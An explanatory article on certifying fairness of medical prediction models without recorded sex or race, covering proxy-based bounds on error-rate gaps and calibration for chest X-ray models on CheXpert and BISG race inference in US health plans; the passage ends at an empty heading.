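The difficulty is that the designer measured the predictor's errors on all patients, and those errors could be concentrated among the few who are sick. If the designer could show that the predictor also errs on only 2.3% of sick patients, in the same proportions, the limit would fall from 100 points to about 8. Showing this would require records of both sex and diagnosis for the same patients, and anyone with enough of those records could measure the gap directly.

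Many findings on chest X-rays are uncommon enough for this to matter. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports how often each of 14 labels appears in the Stanford collection. The table below combines some of these figures with the same sex predictor. It assumes that sick patients are split evenly between predicted men and predicted women and that the model detects 80% of them in each group, so the apparent gap is always zero.

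| Finding | Share of X-ray studies | Largest possible TPR gap | Does Assumption 1 hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 40.3% | 14 points | Yes |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 26.1% | 21 points | Yes |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 15.6% | 35 points | Yes, barely |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 9.2% | 42 points | No |
| Pneumonia | 2.4% | 100 points | No |

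The last two limits come from counting by hand. A sex predictor with 97.7% accuracy therefore gives no information about a gap between women and men in detecting pneumonia, the disease in the RSNA contest.

The pneumonia figure also depends on how the developer treats uncertain reports. The software that labelled the Stanford images marked pneumonia as present in 2.4% of studies and as uncertain in another 8.3%. If the uncertain cases count as pneumonia, the largest possible gap falls from 100 points to 38. That is still too wide to be very useful, and it applies to a looser definition of the disease.

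### The CheXpert experiment

Bharti and colleagues tested their method on the Stanford collection, which contains 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients. They trained one neural network to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality and another, on separate X-rays, to predict the patient's sex. The sex predictor was wrong for 2.3% of images. About 1.5% of all images were of women misclassified as men, and about 0.8% were of men misclassified as women. The collection records sex, so the researchers could hide it, calculate the bounds and then compare them with the true values.

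The diagnostic model flagged 80% of abnormal images among predicted men and 78% among predicted women. The certified limit on the TPR gap was about 10 percentage points, and a correction lowered it to about 6. The researchers repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the test data (an earlier version of the paper reports 500) to see how the results varied.

Using "any abnormality" as the target made this result much easier to obtain. The rates in the paper's appendix imply that about 84% of the test images were abnormal. With so many abnormal images, misplacing 2.3% of all images could not distort the TPRs very much.

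The same choice weakened the limit on the FPR gap, because only about 16% of the images were normal. The model flagged 22% of normal images among predicted men and 19% among predicted women. Given these rates, the FPR gap could be as large as about 30 points, with the model flagging 5% of normal images from men and 36% from women. Equalized odds covers both error rates, so a developer who reported only the 6-point limit would omit the much weaker limit on the FPR gap.

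It is also unclear how a clinician could use a limit for "any abnormality". Pneumonia accounts for about 3% of abnormal images in this collection. Detecting it 50 percentage points less often in women would change the overall TPR gap by only about 1.5 points, so a model with this flaw could easily pass.

The labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports, are another weakness. Irvin and colleagues compared the software with two radiologists' reading of 1,000 reports. They measured how well it found mentions of each category using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false mentions. "No finding", the category closest to the opposite of "any abnormality", had the lowest score of the 14, at 0.77. Most of the specific diseases scored above 0.95.

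### Correcting a model to improve its certificate

The correction adapts a method that Hardt, Price and Srebro devised in 2016 for cases where group membership is known. It adjusts the diagnostic model's output without changing the model. It sorts patients into four categories by their predicted sex and whether the model originally flagged them. For each category, the developer chooses the probability that the final decision will be a flag.

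The group TPRs and FPRs are weighted sums of these four probabilities, so linear programming can find the values that keep diagnostic errors as low as possible while minimizing the certified limits. Kallus and colleagues used the same technique for their smoothness assumption.

How small that is depends on a feature of the formulas above. If the developer changes the TPRs of the proxy groups, the lowest and highest possible gaps move up or down together, and the distance between them stays the same. In the example the interval runs from −8.2 to +2.2 points, so it is 10.4 points wide. The best a developer can do is centre it on zero, which gives a limit of 5.2 points. Theorem 2 of Bharti and colleagues states when this happens. With D standing for U0 − U1, the condition is:

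r0·t0 / (r0 − D) − r1·t1 / (r1 + D) = (D/2) · [1/(r1 + D) + 1/(r0 − D)]

A simpler approach would be to treat the predicted sexes as the real ones and give both proxy groups the same TPR. When the predictor makes both kinds of error equally often, D is zero and the condition requires equal TPRs. Otherwise, equal TPRs are best only when both are exactly 50%. If both proxy groups in the example had a TPR of 80%, the true gap could be anywhere from −4.2 to +6.1 points. Raising the TPR for predicted women to 81% and keeping it at 80% for predicted men would centre the interval on zero.

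The interval is lopsided because most sick patients are detected. When a group's TPR is 80%, removing a missed patient changes it about four times as much as removing a detected one. The predictor misclassified more women as men than men as women. The worst case is therefore that the model missed all 15 of those women, because removing them from the men's group raises the men's TPR considerably.

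The advantage of the optimal correction grows as the predictor's errors become more uneven. Suppose each proxy group has 450 sick patients and a TPR of 80%, and the predictor predicts the wrong sex for 23 patients in total. If the errors are evenly divided, the certified limit is 5.1 points. If all 23 are women predicted to be men, the limit is 8.2 points, and the optimal correction lowers it to about 5.1. In a simulation with a 4% error rate and all errors in one direction, Bharti and colleagues found that equalizing the proxy groups made the certified FPR limit worse than with no correction.

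The linear program printed in both versions of the paper has the signs of D reversed in the denominators on the left, so anyone applying the method needs the condition in Theorem 2 instead, which the proof supports. In the example, keeping the predicted men at 80% and following the printed program would set the predicted women at 76% and produce a limit of about 10 points, worse than the original 8.2. The 6-point limit reported on CheXpert is close to what the condition in Theorem 2 implies, which suggests that the misprint did not affect the experiment.

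This kind of correction cannot reduce the limit below half the width of the interval. If the sick patients are split fairly evenly between the proxy groups, that minimum is roughly twice the predictor's error rate divided by the share of patients who are sick. For CheXpert this gives 2 × 2.3% / 84%, or 5.5 points, so the certified limit of 6 points depends mostly on the sex predictor's accuracy and how common abnormalities are. For a disease affecting 2% of patients, certifying a limit of 5 points would require a predictor that is wrong for at most about 1 patient in 2,000.

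The same rule applies to the FPR, with the share of healthy patients in the denominator. The FPR gap is therefore harder to certify when a finding is very common, and the TPR gap is harder to certify when it is rare. Even for a finding that affects half of all patients, the lowest bound possible with this sex predictor would be about 9 points for either gap.

The correction also causes some patients to be misclassified. For example, a developer could lower the TPR of the predicted women from 84% to 81% by withdrawing one flag in 28 at random, but the model would then miss about 15 sick patients it had originally detected. The developer could instead raise the men's TPR by flagging some unflagged patients at random, but many of them may be healthy. On CheXpert, the optimal correction increased the overall loss, a measure that combines both kinds of error, more than equalizing the proxy groups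 did. Bharti and colleagues describe the increase as small and leave it to policy makers, medical experts and others to judge whether it is acceptable.

### A better certificate with a larger true gap

The researchers could check the true gaps on CheXpert. The simpler correction, equalizing the proxy groups, left a smaller true gap than their own method did, although its certified limit was larger. They concede that a reader might therefore prefer the simpler correction.

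In the worked example, this can happen if the model detects disease in the misplaced patients about as often as in the rest of their proxy group. Equalizing the proxy groups' TPRs then removes the true gap. The optimal correction leaves a gap of about 0.9 points because it sets the two TPRs slightly apart to protect against a worse arrangement of errors.

Bharti and colleagues reply that a developer without records of sex cannot measure the true gap and can only compare the limits. That is a good reason to report the limit but a weaker reason to choose a model by it. In the example, the optimal correction lowers the limit by less than a point, from 6.1 to 5.2, and adds about as much to the gap patients would probably experience. The correction makes more sense when the predictor's errors are very uneven, or when the developer has reason to suspect that the predictor and the diagnostic model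 fail on the same patients.

The choice depends on how likely the bad arrangements are. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) analyses a favourable case, in which the two models' errors are independent once a patient's true group and diagnosis are known. The gap between the proxy groups is then a fixed fraction of the true gap. That fraction depends on how often the predictor errs in each group and on how the sick patients divide between the groups. If all 23 errors in the example fell on sick patients, the fraction would be 0.95, and the apparent gap of 4 points would mean a true gap of 4.2 points in women's favour. Without the independence assumption, the true gap could be anywhere from 8.2 points in women's favour to 2.2 in men's.

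Under this assumption, the proxy gap is never larger than the true gap. Awasthi and colleagues also found that, for a given number of errors and groups of equal size, the predictor that best estimates the gap makes all its errors in one group. If a predictor errs on 25% of sick patients, a true gap of 10 points appears as 5 points when the errors are evenly divided and 6.7 points when they all fall in one group. The worst-case limit, however, is tighter when errors are evenly divided. In the uncorrected example above, uneven errors widened it from 5.1 to 8.2 points. The predictor's designer would therefore need to know which calculation the developer will use.

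Real data often violate the independence assumption. Awasthi and colleagues trained seven sex predictors on a standard income dataset, where the true TPR gap was 11.5 points. Six of the seven estimates were too high, which under independence could have happened only by chance. All seven predictors were between 82% and 85% accurate, but their estimates ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points, and the least accurate predictor gave the best estimate.

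The same paper proves that even the most accurate sex predictor possible can produce an apparent gap of 100 points where there is none, which can happen if the sex predictor and the diagnostic model rely on the same feature. For example, a mark on X-rays might be more common in healthy men than in healthy women but equally common in sick men and sick women. The sex predictor might label everyone with the mark a man and everyone else a woman, and the diagnostic model might flag exactly the patients with the mark. Every sick patient labeled a man would then be flagged and no sick patient labeled a woman would be, although the model flags sick men and sick women at the same rate. On CheXpert, both networks use the same kind of image, so they could plausibly share features or fail on the same poor-quality X-rays.

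A developer can estimate the fraction and correct for it using some patients whose group and diagnosis are both on record. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on football players, using age and skill to predict high wages, and names to predict nationality. The assumption is reasonable there, because a name has little to do with skill once nationality is known. The uncorrected estimate of the gap was off by 8.3 points on average, and correcting it with data on 250 players reduced the error to 4.6 points. On the income data, where the assumption failed, the uncorrected estimate remained the most accurate.

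*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) proves that the simpler correction, made with error-prone group labels, cannot widen the true gap if two conditions hold. The errors must be independent in the sense above, and the error rates of the two groups must not add up to more than 100%, which is easy to meet. If either condition fails, the correction can widen the gap, and the paper's counterexamples depart only moderately from independence.

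Their guarantee does not transfer directly to a hospital with no record of sex. It assumes that the labels are unreliable only while the developer is working out the correction, and that each new patient's true group is known. The hospital would have to rely on the predictor at both stages.

In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) propose measuring the gap by combining three suitably chosen predictors, all of which can be inaccurate. They prefer weak predictors partly because these reveal less about each person. Bharti and colleagues' limit, by contrast, becomes useful only when a single predictor identifies almost everyone's sex correctly, and predicting a sensitive attribute that accurately is itself a privacy risk.

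### Uncertainty in the error rates

Theorem 1 assumes U0 and U1 are known exactly, but the designer has to estimate them from a sample. Suppose the rates in the worked example came from testing the predictor on 1,000 patients, with 15 errors of one kind and 8 of the other. At the 95% confidence level, the true rates could be as high as 2.5% and 1.6%, which would raise the certified limit from 8.2 to about 12 points. With 10,000 patients and the same error rates, the limit would be about 9 points.

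The resampling in the CheXpert experiment does not cover this uncertainty. It varies the data on predicted sex, diagnosis and the model's decision but keeps the two error rates fixed. A 95% certificate would need the upper ends of the confidence intervals for U0 and U1, plus a margin for chance variation in the proxy groups' TPRs. Neither the 10-point nor the 6-point figure includes both adjustments, so both figures are better read as estimates of a worst-case limit than as guarantees with a stated confidence level.

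Repeated images of the same patient make the problem worse. The Stanford collection has more than three X-rays per patient on average, and a predictor that gets a patient's sex wrong on one will probably get it wrong on others. Ten thousand X-rays from the collection therefore give less information about the error rates than one X-ray from each of ten thousand patients would. When calculating the margin, a designer should count patients, or resample whole patients rather than single images.

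The designer's error rates must also hold for the developer's patients. Bharti and colleagues ensure this by assuming that both datasets come from the same population. If the predictor made twice as many errors of each kind on the developer's patients, the largest possible gap in the worked example would be 12.4 points, but the certified limit would still be 8.2.

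## A chest X-ray risk score: bounding calibration error across sex and race groups

The equalized odds bound limits how far a model's error rates can differ between women and men. But equal error rates can be the wrong aim when a disease is more common in one group than another. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) give the example of breast cancer screening, where older women generally have a higher risk than younger women. They instead bound how far a model's reported risks can be from the true risks in each group, again without knowing which group each patient belongs to. Three of the four researchers also wrote the equalized odds paper.

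### Why equal error rates can be the wrong aim

Suppose a model sorts mammograms into two risk levels, 0.2% and 10%, and both figures are correct for women of any age. A clinic recalls the women at 10% for further tests. These numbers are invented.

| | Younger women | Older women |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| At 10% risk, recalled | 500 | 1,500 |
| Cancers among them | 50 | 150 |
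| At 0.2% risk, not recalled | 9,500 | 8,500 |
| Cancers among them | 19 | 17 |
| TPR | 72% | 90% |
| FPR | 4.5% | 13.7% |

Every risk is correct and the clinic applies the same threshold to everyone, yet both error rates differ between younger and older women. To raise the younger women's TPR to 90%, the clinic would have to recall about 6,000 more of them, each at 0.2% risk, and would find 12 more cancers. To lower the older women's FPR to 4.5%, it would have to stop recalling about 1,000 women at 10% risk, of whom about 100 have cancer.

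In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that a model that gives every patient the best possible risk estimate, using group membership where it helps, is calibrated in each group but does not generally have equal error rates. They also show that if a disease looks the same in every group and only its frequency differs, a model that ignores group membership has equal error rates but is not calibrated in each group.

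Chest X-rays may come close to that case. Suppose fluid around the lungs looks the same in Black and white patients but is less common in Black patients. A given shadow is then less likely to be fluid in a Black patient, so a model that uses only the image will overstate the risk for Black patients and understate it for white patients. Certifying equal error rates therefore does not certify calibration, or vice versa.

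Differences in disease frequency do not explain every gap between groups. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, resampled the test images from two datasets so that the groups matched in age and disease frequency. This removed only part of the differences in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).

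The case for calibration also rests on assumptions. Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate prediction benefits every group and that the data represent the patients the model will serve. Biased diagnoses can distort calibration, just as they distort error rates.

### Two measures of calibration error

Let g be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, let f be the predicted risk, and let Y be 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the rest. E stands for the average over all patients. Multiaccuracy requires that the average predicted risk in each group match the frequency of the disease there. The size of a violation is:

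multiaccuracy violation = |E[g · (f − Y)]|

Multicalibration, which Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Multicalibration*, is stricter. It requires a match at every level of predicted risk, so that errors at one level cannot cancel errors at another:

multicalibration violation = average over risk levels v of |E[g · (f − Y) | f = v]|

The groups on the list can overlap. A Black woman belongs to the groups for women, Black patients and Black women, and the predicted risks must be calibrated for all three. A model is α-multicalibrated if no group's violation exceeds α.

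As an invented example, take 1,000 patients, 400 of them women:

| | Women with a predicted risk of 20% | Women with a predicted risk of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 200 | 200 |
| Cases the model predicts | 40 | 120 |
| Actual cases | 60 | 100 |

The model predicts 160 cases in total and there are 160, so the multiaccuracy violation is zero. But it predicts 20 cases too few in the first column and 20 too many in the second. These errors add up to 40 cases among 1,000 patients, so the multicalibration violation is 0.04.

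The predictions in this example are wrong by 10 percentage points in both columns. The violation is only 0.04 because the formula averages over all patients and counts everyone outside the group as zero. Dividing the violation by the group's share of patients gives the average error within the group (0.04 / 0.4 = 0.10).

### The bound when the groups are unknown

Now suppose the developer does not know who is a woman, and the table describes the patients whom an attribute predictor calls women. The main result of Bharti and colleagues is that, for each group:

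true violation ≤ violation in the proxy group + min(err, √(MSE × err))

The developer can calculate the violation in the proxy group, which is 0.04 here. The predictor's designer supplies err, the share of all patients whose group membership the predictor gets wrong. MSE is the diagnostic model's mean squared error, the average of (f − Y)², and calculating it requires only predictions and diagnoses.

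The proof uses the fact that the true group and the proxy group differ only in the misplaced patients. Each misplaced patient changes the total by at most one case, because f and Y both lie between 0 and 1. So if the sex predictor misplaces 27 patients in 1,000, the violation can change by at most 0.027.

The square root comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product. An accurate diagnostic model cannot be badly wrong about many of the misplaced patients, because that would raise its MSE. The square root is the smaller of the two terms only when the MSE is below the attribute predictor's error rate of 0.027. With an MSE of 0.15, it is √(0.15 × 0.027) = 0.064, so it does not tighten the bound. With an MSE of 0.01, it would be 0.016.

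With an MSE of 0.15, the true violation for women is at most 0.04 + 0.027 = 0.067. If women make up 40% of patients, their predicted risks are wrong by at most 17 percentage points on average.

Unlike the equalized odds bound, this one holds regardless of the diagnostic model's accuracy. The published version of the paper proves that the bound is tight, though a population that reaches it may not match everything the developer knows. Bharti and colleagues note that Fréchet-Hoeffding limits could narrow the bound if the developer used all the available data, including how often the predictor makes each kind of error.

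### Recalibrating the model on proxy groups

The developer cannot reduce the attribute predictor's errors but can change the diagnostic model. Bharti and colleagues use an existing algorithm for this:

1. Choose a tolerance α and restrict the predicted risks to multiples of it. With α = 0.001, these are 0.1%, 0.2% and so on.
2. Sort the patients into cells by proxy group and predicted risk, such as predicted women with a risk of 20%. Patients in overlapping groups belong to several cells.
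3. In each cell, subtract the predicted risk from the share of patients who are ill. Square the difference and multiply it by the cell's share of all patients.
4. Add up the results for each group. If no group's total exceeds α, stop.
5. Otherwise, find the cell with the largest result, change its predicted risk to the observed share of ill patients (rounded to the nearest allowed value), and return to step 2.

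In the example, each of the two cells contributes 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002, so the total for predicted women is 0.004. The algorithm raises one cell's risk from 20% to 30%, lowers the other's from 60% to 50%, and then stops. The violation in the proxy group falls from 0.04 to zero, and the bound falls from 0.067 to 0.027.

Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it, but the algorithm eventually stops because, apart from rounding, each correction lowers the MSE by the amount calculated in step 3, and the MSE cannot fall below zero. It provably takes fewer than 4/α² rounds and leaves a violation of at most √α in every proxy group. For α = 0.001, that means fewer than 4 million rounds and a violation of at most 0.032.

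Both parts of the bound that can change therefore tend to fall. Bharti and colleagues prove that the bound cannot rise if the new model's largest violation in any proxy group is below the old model's smallest, and the new model's MSE is no higher than the old model's. The algorithm does not quite guarantee these conditions, because rounding can raise the MSE slightly. The developer can calculate the bound before and after running the algorithm and keep whichever model has the smaller bound.

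A hospital that adopts the recalibrated model must run the attribute predictor on every new patient, because predicted sex and race affect the reported risk. If the predictor misclassifies a Black patient as white, the model will apply the correction meant for white patients. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that such predictors can reinforce discrimination and call for discussion with stakeholders before anyone uses them.

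### The CheXpert experiment

The researchers tested the method on 127,118 chest X-rays from the Stanford collection, the same sample Glocker and colleagues used. The task was to estimate the risk of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). One neural network predicted sex and race from the images, and the researchers combined its predictions to form groups such as Asian women. They report 14 groups, but the paper's appendix lists 11, which is the number that two sexes and three races yield (two by sex, three by race and six by both).

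They bounded the violation for three diagnostic models: a decision tree and a linear model that used image features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, and a neural network trained directly on the X-rays. The bound for the decision tree was about 0.42, and recalibration lowered it to about 0.13. The bounds for the linear model and the neural network were already about 0.11 and 0.12, and recalibration barely changed them. On Californian census data, recalibrating decision trees lowered the bound from 0.21 to 0.13 for predicting income and from 0.25 to 0.09 for predicting public health insurance.

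The decision tree's improvement seems to come more from fixing a bad model than from helping small groups. Only a large group could produce a figure as high as 0.42. If that group was white patients, for whom the attribute predictor's error rate was 9.2%, the violation in the proxy group was about 0.33. White patients make up 78% of the sample, so the tree's predicted risks would have been wrong by about 40 percentage points on average. A developer could have found this error by checking calibration across all patients, without any information about race or sex.

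*When is multicalibration postprocessing necessary*, by Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), reports that models with good overall calibration tend to be fairly well multicalibrated without further correction. The other two models, the linear model and the neural network, fit this pattern, with a violation of only about 0.03 in the proxy groups. Most of the 0.11 and 0.12 therefore reflects uncertainty about who belongs to which group, which recalibration cannot reduce.

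### Which groups the certificate protects

A group's violation cannot exceed its share of patients, even if the model gives every sick member a risk of 0% and every healthy member a risk of 100%. A bound of 0.13 is therefore uninformative for any group that makes up less than 13% of patients.

The table below applies this to the 38,240 test images, using the counts Glocker and colleagues report. The second column is also the error rate of a predictor that always predicts "not a member". The fourth column divides 0.13 by the group's share. The last column divides the attribute predictor's error rate by that share, which gives the best result recalibration could achieve by removing every violation in the proxy groups. This last calculation assumes that the diagnostic model's MSE is above the attribute predictor's error rate.

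| Group | Share of test images | Attribute predictor's error rate | Average calibration error that 0.13 allows within the group | Lowest limit that recalibration could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 78.0% | 9.2% | 17 points | 12 points |
| Men | 58.2% | 2.7% | 22 points | 5 points |
| White men | 46.4% | 6.7% | 28 points | 14 points |
| Women | 41.8% | 2.7% | 31 points | 6 points |
| White women | 31.6% | 6.2% | 41 points | 20 points |
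| Asian | 14.8% | 6.8% | 88 points | 46 points |
| Asian men | 8.3% | 3.9% | Any error | 47 points |
| Black | 7.2% | 3.9% | Any error | 54 points |
| Asian women | 6.5% | 3.4% | Any error | 52 points |
| Black women | 3.7% | 2.0% | Any error | 55 points |
| Black men | 3.5% | 2.1% | Any error | 60 points |

(The published count of Black women in the test set is 50 lower than the other totals imply. The table uses the implied count.)

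The certificate is vacuous for five of the 11 groups, including Black patients as a whole, and almost vacuous for Asian patients. Of the 2,746 images of Black patients, 897 show an effusion. A model that gave every Black patient a risk of zero would miss all of them, yet its violation for Black patients would be 897/38,240, or 0.023, which is far below 0.13. Even for women, the certificate would allow a model's average predicted risk to be 10% when the true figure was 41%.

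The low error rates of the attribute predictors, which Bharti and colleagues describe as highly accurate, partly reflect how small some of the groups are. The predictor for Black women has the lowest error rate, at 2.0%, but one that always answered "not a member" would be wrong for only 3.7% of images. For each of the six Asian and Black groups, the trained predictor makes between 46% and 60% as many errors as this baseline, compared with about 6% as many for women.

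The trivial predictor produces exactly the vacuous bound because its proxy group is empty, so there is no violation to measure, and its error rate equals the group's share. A trained predictor gives a tighter bound only if its error rate plus the violation in its proxy group is less than that share. For Black patients, the violation in the proxy group would have to be below 0.033.

The developer could publish a separate bound for each group instead of the single worst figure. This would help men and women most, because the 0.13 probably comes from the high error rate for white patients. It would help Black patients much less, since their average error could still be 54 points even after perfect recalibration. Certifying an average error of at most 5 points for them would require a race predictor that is wrong for at most about 1 patient in 280, while the actual predictor is wrong for about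 1 in 26.

These figures also leave out many patients. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* lists race as unknown for 28.2% of patients in the full Stanford collection, but the experiment's sample contains only white, Asian and Black patients. Nobody has measured the race predictor's errors on patients with no recorded race, although missing records are the reason for using the method.

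### A useless model can earn a better certificate

About 41% of the test images show an effusion. A model that gave every patient a risk of 41% could not distinguish patients who have an effusion from those who don't. Yet its violation would be at most 0.006 for each sex and each race, because effusion is about equally common in most of these groups and the main exception, Black patients, is a small group. Its bound would probably be slightly under 0.1, lower than that of any of the three real models.

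A calibration certificate therefore needs an accompanying measure of diagnostic performance. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) recommend the same in *Measuring multi-calibration*, and mention sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the model leaves unflagged) as possible measures. A hospital without group records then again faces the problem of bounding error rates by group.

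### Giving small groups more weight

Dividing every violation by the group's share and certifying the result would address the group-size problem, but Guy and colleagues explain that estimates for small groups are noisy. The test set contains only 879 Black patients. If a model sorted them evenly into ten levels of risk, each level would have about 88 patients. With a third of them ill, chance alone would make even a perfectly calibrated model look wrong by about 4 percentage points.

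Guy and colleagues propose a compromise that weights each group roughly by the square root of its size. Black patients would have a weight of about 0.27 instead of 0.07, so the same error would count almost four times as much as in Bharti and colleagues' formula. When Guy and colleagues removed the weighting in their experiments, the measure became noisy. But their method requires knowing each patient's group, and the noise it reduces is far smaller than the 54 points of uncertainty that the race predictor's errors create for Black patients. Better information about which patients are Black would help more than a different weighting.

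Rare diseases need a further adjustment. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that gives everyone a risk of zero is wrong by only 2 percentage points on average, although it misses every case. An error of 2 points is 5% of a 40% risk but 100% of a 2% risk. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023), in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, observe that multicalibrated models can have larger percentage errors in groups where the outcome is less common, so clinicians could learn to distrust the predictions for those groups. Proportional multicalibration addresses this by measuring error relative to the risk.

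## Health plans that infer race from surname and address

The attribute predictors in the last two sections used X-rays, which a US health plan doesn't have for most of its members. It has their names and addresses, but often not their race or ethnicity. In commercial plans in 2019, about 76% of records were incomplete for race and 94% for ethnicity, according to PBGH's *Improving the Collection and Use of Race Ethnicity and Language Data* (2022). The standard way to fill the gap is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from surname and neighbourhood. BISG is also used in lending, voting and social media, according to *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023).

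### One patient, from surname to result

BISG starts from a census table of surnames. In the example in R-bloggers' *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (2026), someone called Johnson has a 34.41% chance of being Black and a 54.38% chance of being white. Bayes' rule then combines these figures with the patient's address:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

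P(place | race) is the share of a group's national population that lives in the patient's neighbourhood. The neighbourhood below is invented.

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from the surname Johnson | 34.41% | 54.38% | 11.21% |
| Neighbourhood residents per million of the group nationally | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Product | 10.32 | 1.63 | 0.34 |
| Product divided by the total (12.29) | 84% | 13% | 3% |

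The surname alone suggested that this patient was white, but adding the address reverses that conclusion. If the neighbourhood had instead been home to 2 in every million Black Americans, 10 in every million white Americans and 5 in every million others, a patient with the same surname would have had a 10% chance of being Black.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues note that relatives who share a surname often live near one another, which violates this assumption. The error can be large. *all the little decisions we have to make when developing public facing software* (2025) tests the surname Lee in Spokane County, Washington, where 2% of residents are Asian. Ordinary BISG gives a 27% chance that a resident named Lee is Asian or Pacific Islander, and adding a calibration step lowers this to 11%.

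*Addressing census data problems in race imputation* (Imai, Olivella and Rosenman) reports that the census often counts no members of a minority group in places where some live. BISG then sets P(place | race) to zero, which gives those people a zero probability of belonging to their own group, whatever their surname. Many minority surnames are also missing from the census surname list.

### Who uses it, and how accurate it is

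Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, has its own version, which combines BISG with first names, coverage details and the race code in Medicare's administrative records to estimate the probability that each enrollee belongs to each of six groups. *Stratified Reporting*, from the agency that runs Medicare (CMS), lists yearly reports on the quality of care by race from 2015 to May 2024. The last report found that disparities in clinical care were most common for Native American and African-American enrollees, according to AHA's *CMS releases report on Medicare Advantage coverage disparities* (2024).

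Other health plans infer race mainly to report on quality. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit, sets the quality measures most of them use. Plans break down 24 of its measures by race, including colorectal cancer screening and blood pressure control. NCQA prefers members' own answers but allows inference where these are missing, according to its *Race and Ethnicity Stratification Resource Guide* (2026). Plans' sources include BISG and commercial data vendors such as Acxiom, according to a presentation published by NAIC (2024), the association of US insurance regulators. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*, 19% of the Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts members studied had stated their race, and an expanded form of BISG was used to infer it for the other 81%.

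The table below compares Medicare's accuracy figures, from Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Medicare Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (MBISG) File User Guide* (2026), with results for 1.85 million North Carolina voters. The voter results are calculated from counts published by Xin and colleagues, who used a variant of BISG that adds first names and gave each voter the most probable label.

| Group | Medicare: AUC | North Carolina: members of the group who get the right label | North Carolina: people with the label who belong to the group |
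|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.97 | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 0.99 | 65% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 79% | 74% |
| Asian (with Pacific Islander in Medicare) | 0.99 | 57% | 67% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.84 | not reported separately | not reported separately |

The Medicare figures look much better partly because AUC measures only how well the probabilities rank people, and partly because Medicare starts with a race code that a commercial plan may lack. Using only names and addresses, the algorithm labelled 32% of Black voters in North Carolina as white.

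The weakest results are for American Indian and Alaska Native people and for people of more than one race. For the first group, the Medicare guide advises caution and, ideally, an effective sample of at least 300. It recommends against drawing any conclusions from the multiracial probability. Medicare's algorithm identifies American Indian and Alaska Native people much less well than Black, white, Hispanic or Asian enrollees, even though they are one of the two groups with the most disparities in Medicare's 2024 report. Medicare also has an older algorithm, and the health department's inspector general (OIG) found that 28% of the people that algorithm labelled Hispanic did not describe themselves that way in nursing home assessments.

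A health plan could not issue a useful fairness certificate with race labels as inaccurate as North Carolina's. Of every 1,000 voters there, the algorithm labels 205 as Black, 54 of them wrongly, and misses 83 Black voters. Suppose a plan with such labels compared screening rates between Black members and everyone else, and both rates were around 60%. The partial identification set, which is the range of differences consistent with the data, would be about 76 percentage points wide, so the plan could not certify any limit on the difference below 38 points. Health plans publish single estimates rather than these ranges.

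### Why good guesses can still give a wrong gap

A hypothetical health plan has 1,000 members in each of two neighbourhoods, all of them Black or white. BISG gives each member an 80% chance of being Black in the first neighbourhood and a 20% chance in the second, which are the true proportions. Across the plan, 64% of Black members and 76% of white members have had a cancer screening, a gap of 12 points. The gap could arise because the first neighbourhood has fewer clinics, so everyone there is screened less, or because doctors in both neighbourhoods offer Black patients fewer screenings.

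| | Gap if screening depends only on neighbourhood | Gap if screening depends only on race |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 12 points | 12 points |
| Give each member the more probable label | 20 points | 7 points |
| Count each member partly in both groups, weighted by probability | 12 points | 4 points |
| Use the probability as a predictor in a regression | 33 points | 12 points |

Hard labels give the wrong answer in both cases because they compare neighbourhoods instead of races. Weighting is right only if race makes no difference within a neighbourhood, and the regression is right only if neighbourhood makes no difference within a race. These are the two assumptions compared in the warfarin example, and a plan cannot test them without records of race.

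The problem is smaller when the probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. In Medicare, 90% of enrollees have a probability above 0.90 for one group. If the two neighbourhoods' figures were 95% and 5%, and screening still depended only on race, the measured gap would be 11 points with hard labels and 10 with weighting.

The Medicare guide favours multiple imputation, in which an analyst assigns each person a race at random according to the probabilities, repeats this many times and combines the results. This accounts for uncertainty about each label, but weighting approximates the same method, so multiple imputation would also find a gap of about 4 points where the true gap is 12. The guide accepts hard labels as a simpler option but warns that they understate statistical error and undercount small groups. Researchers still use hard labels. For example, *Trends in medical debt in the United States*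 assigned each borrower the single most probable race.

A newer method, BIRDiE, uses surnames to correct the estimate. As Xin and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This assumption is weaker than assuming that neighbourhood does not matter, but a plan without race records cannot fully test either assumption.

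### A distorted audit in North Carolina

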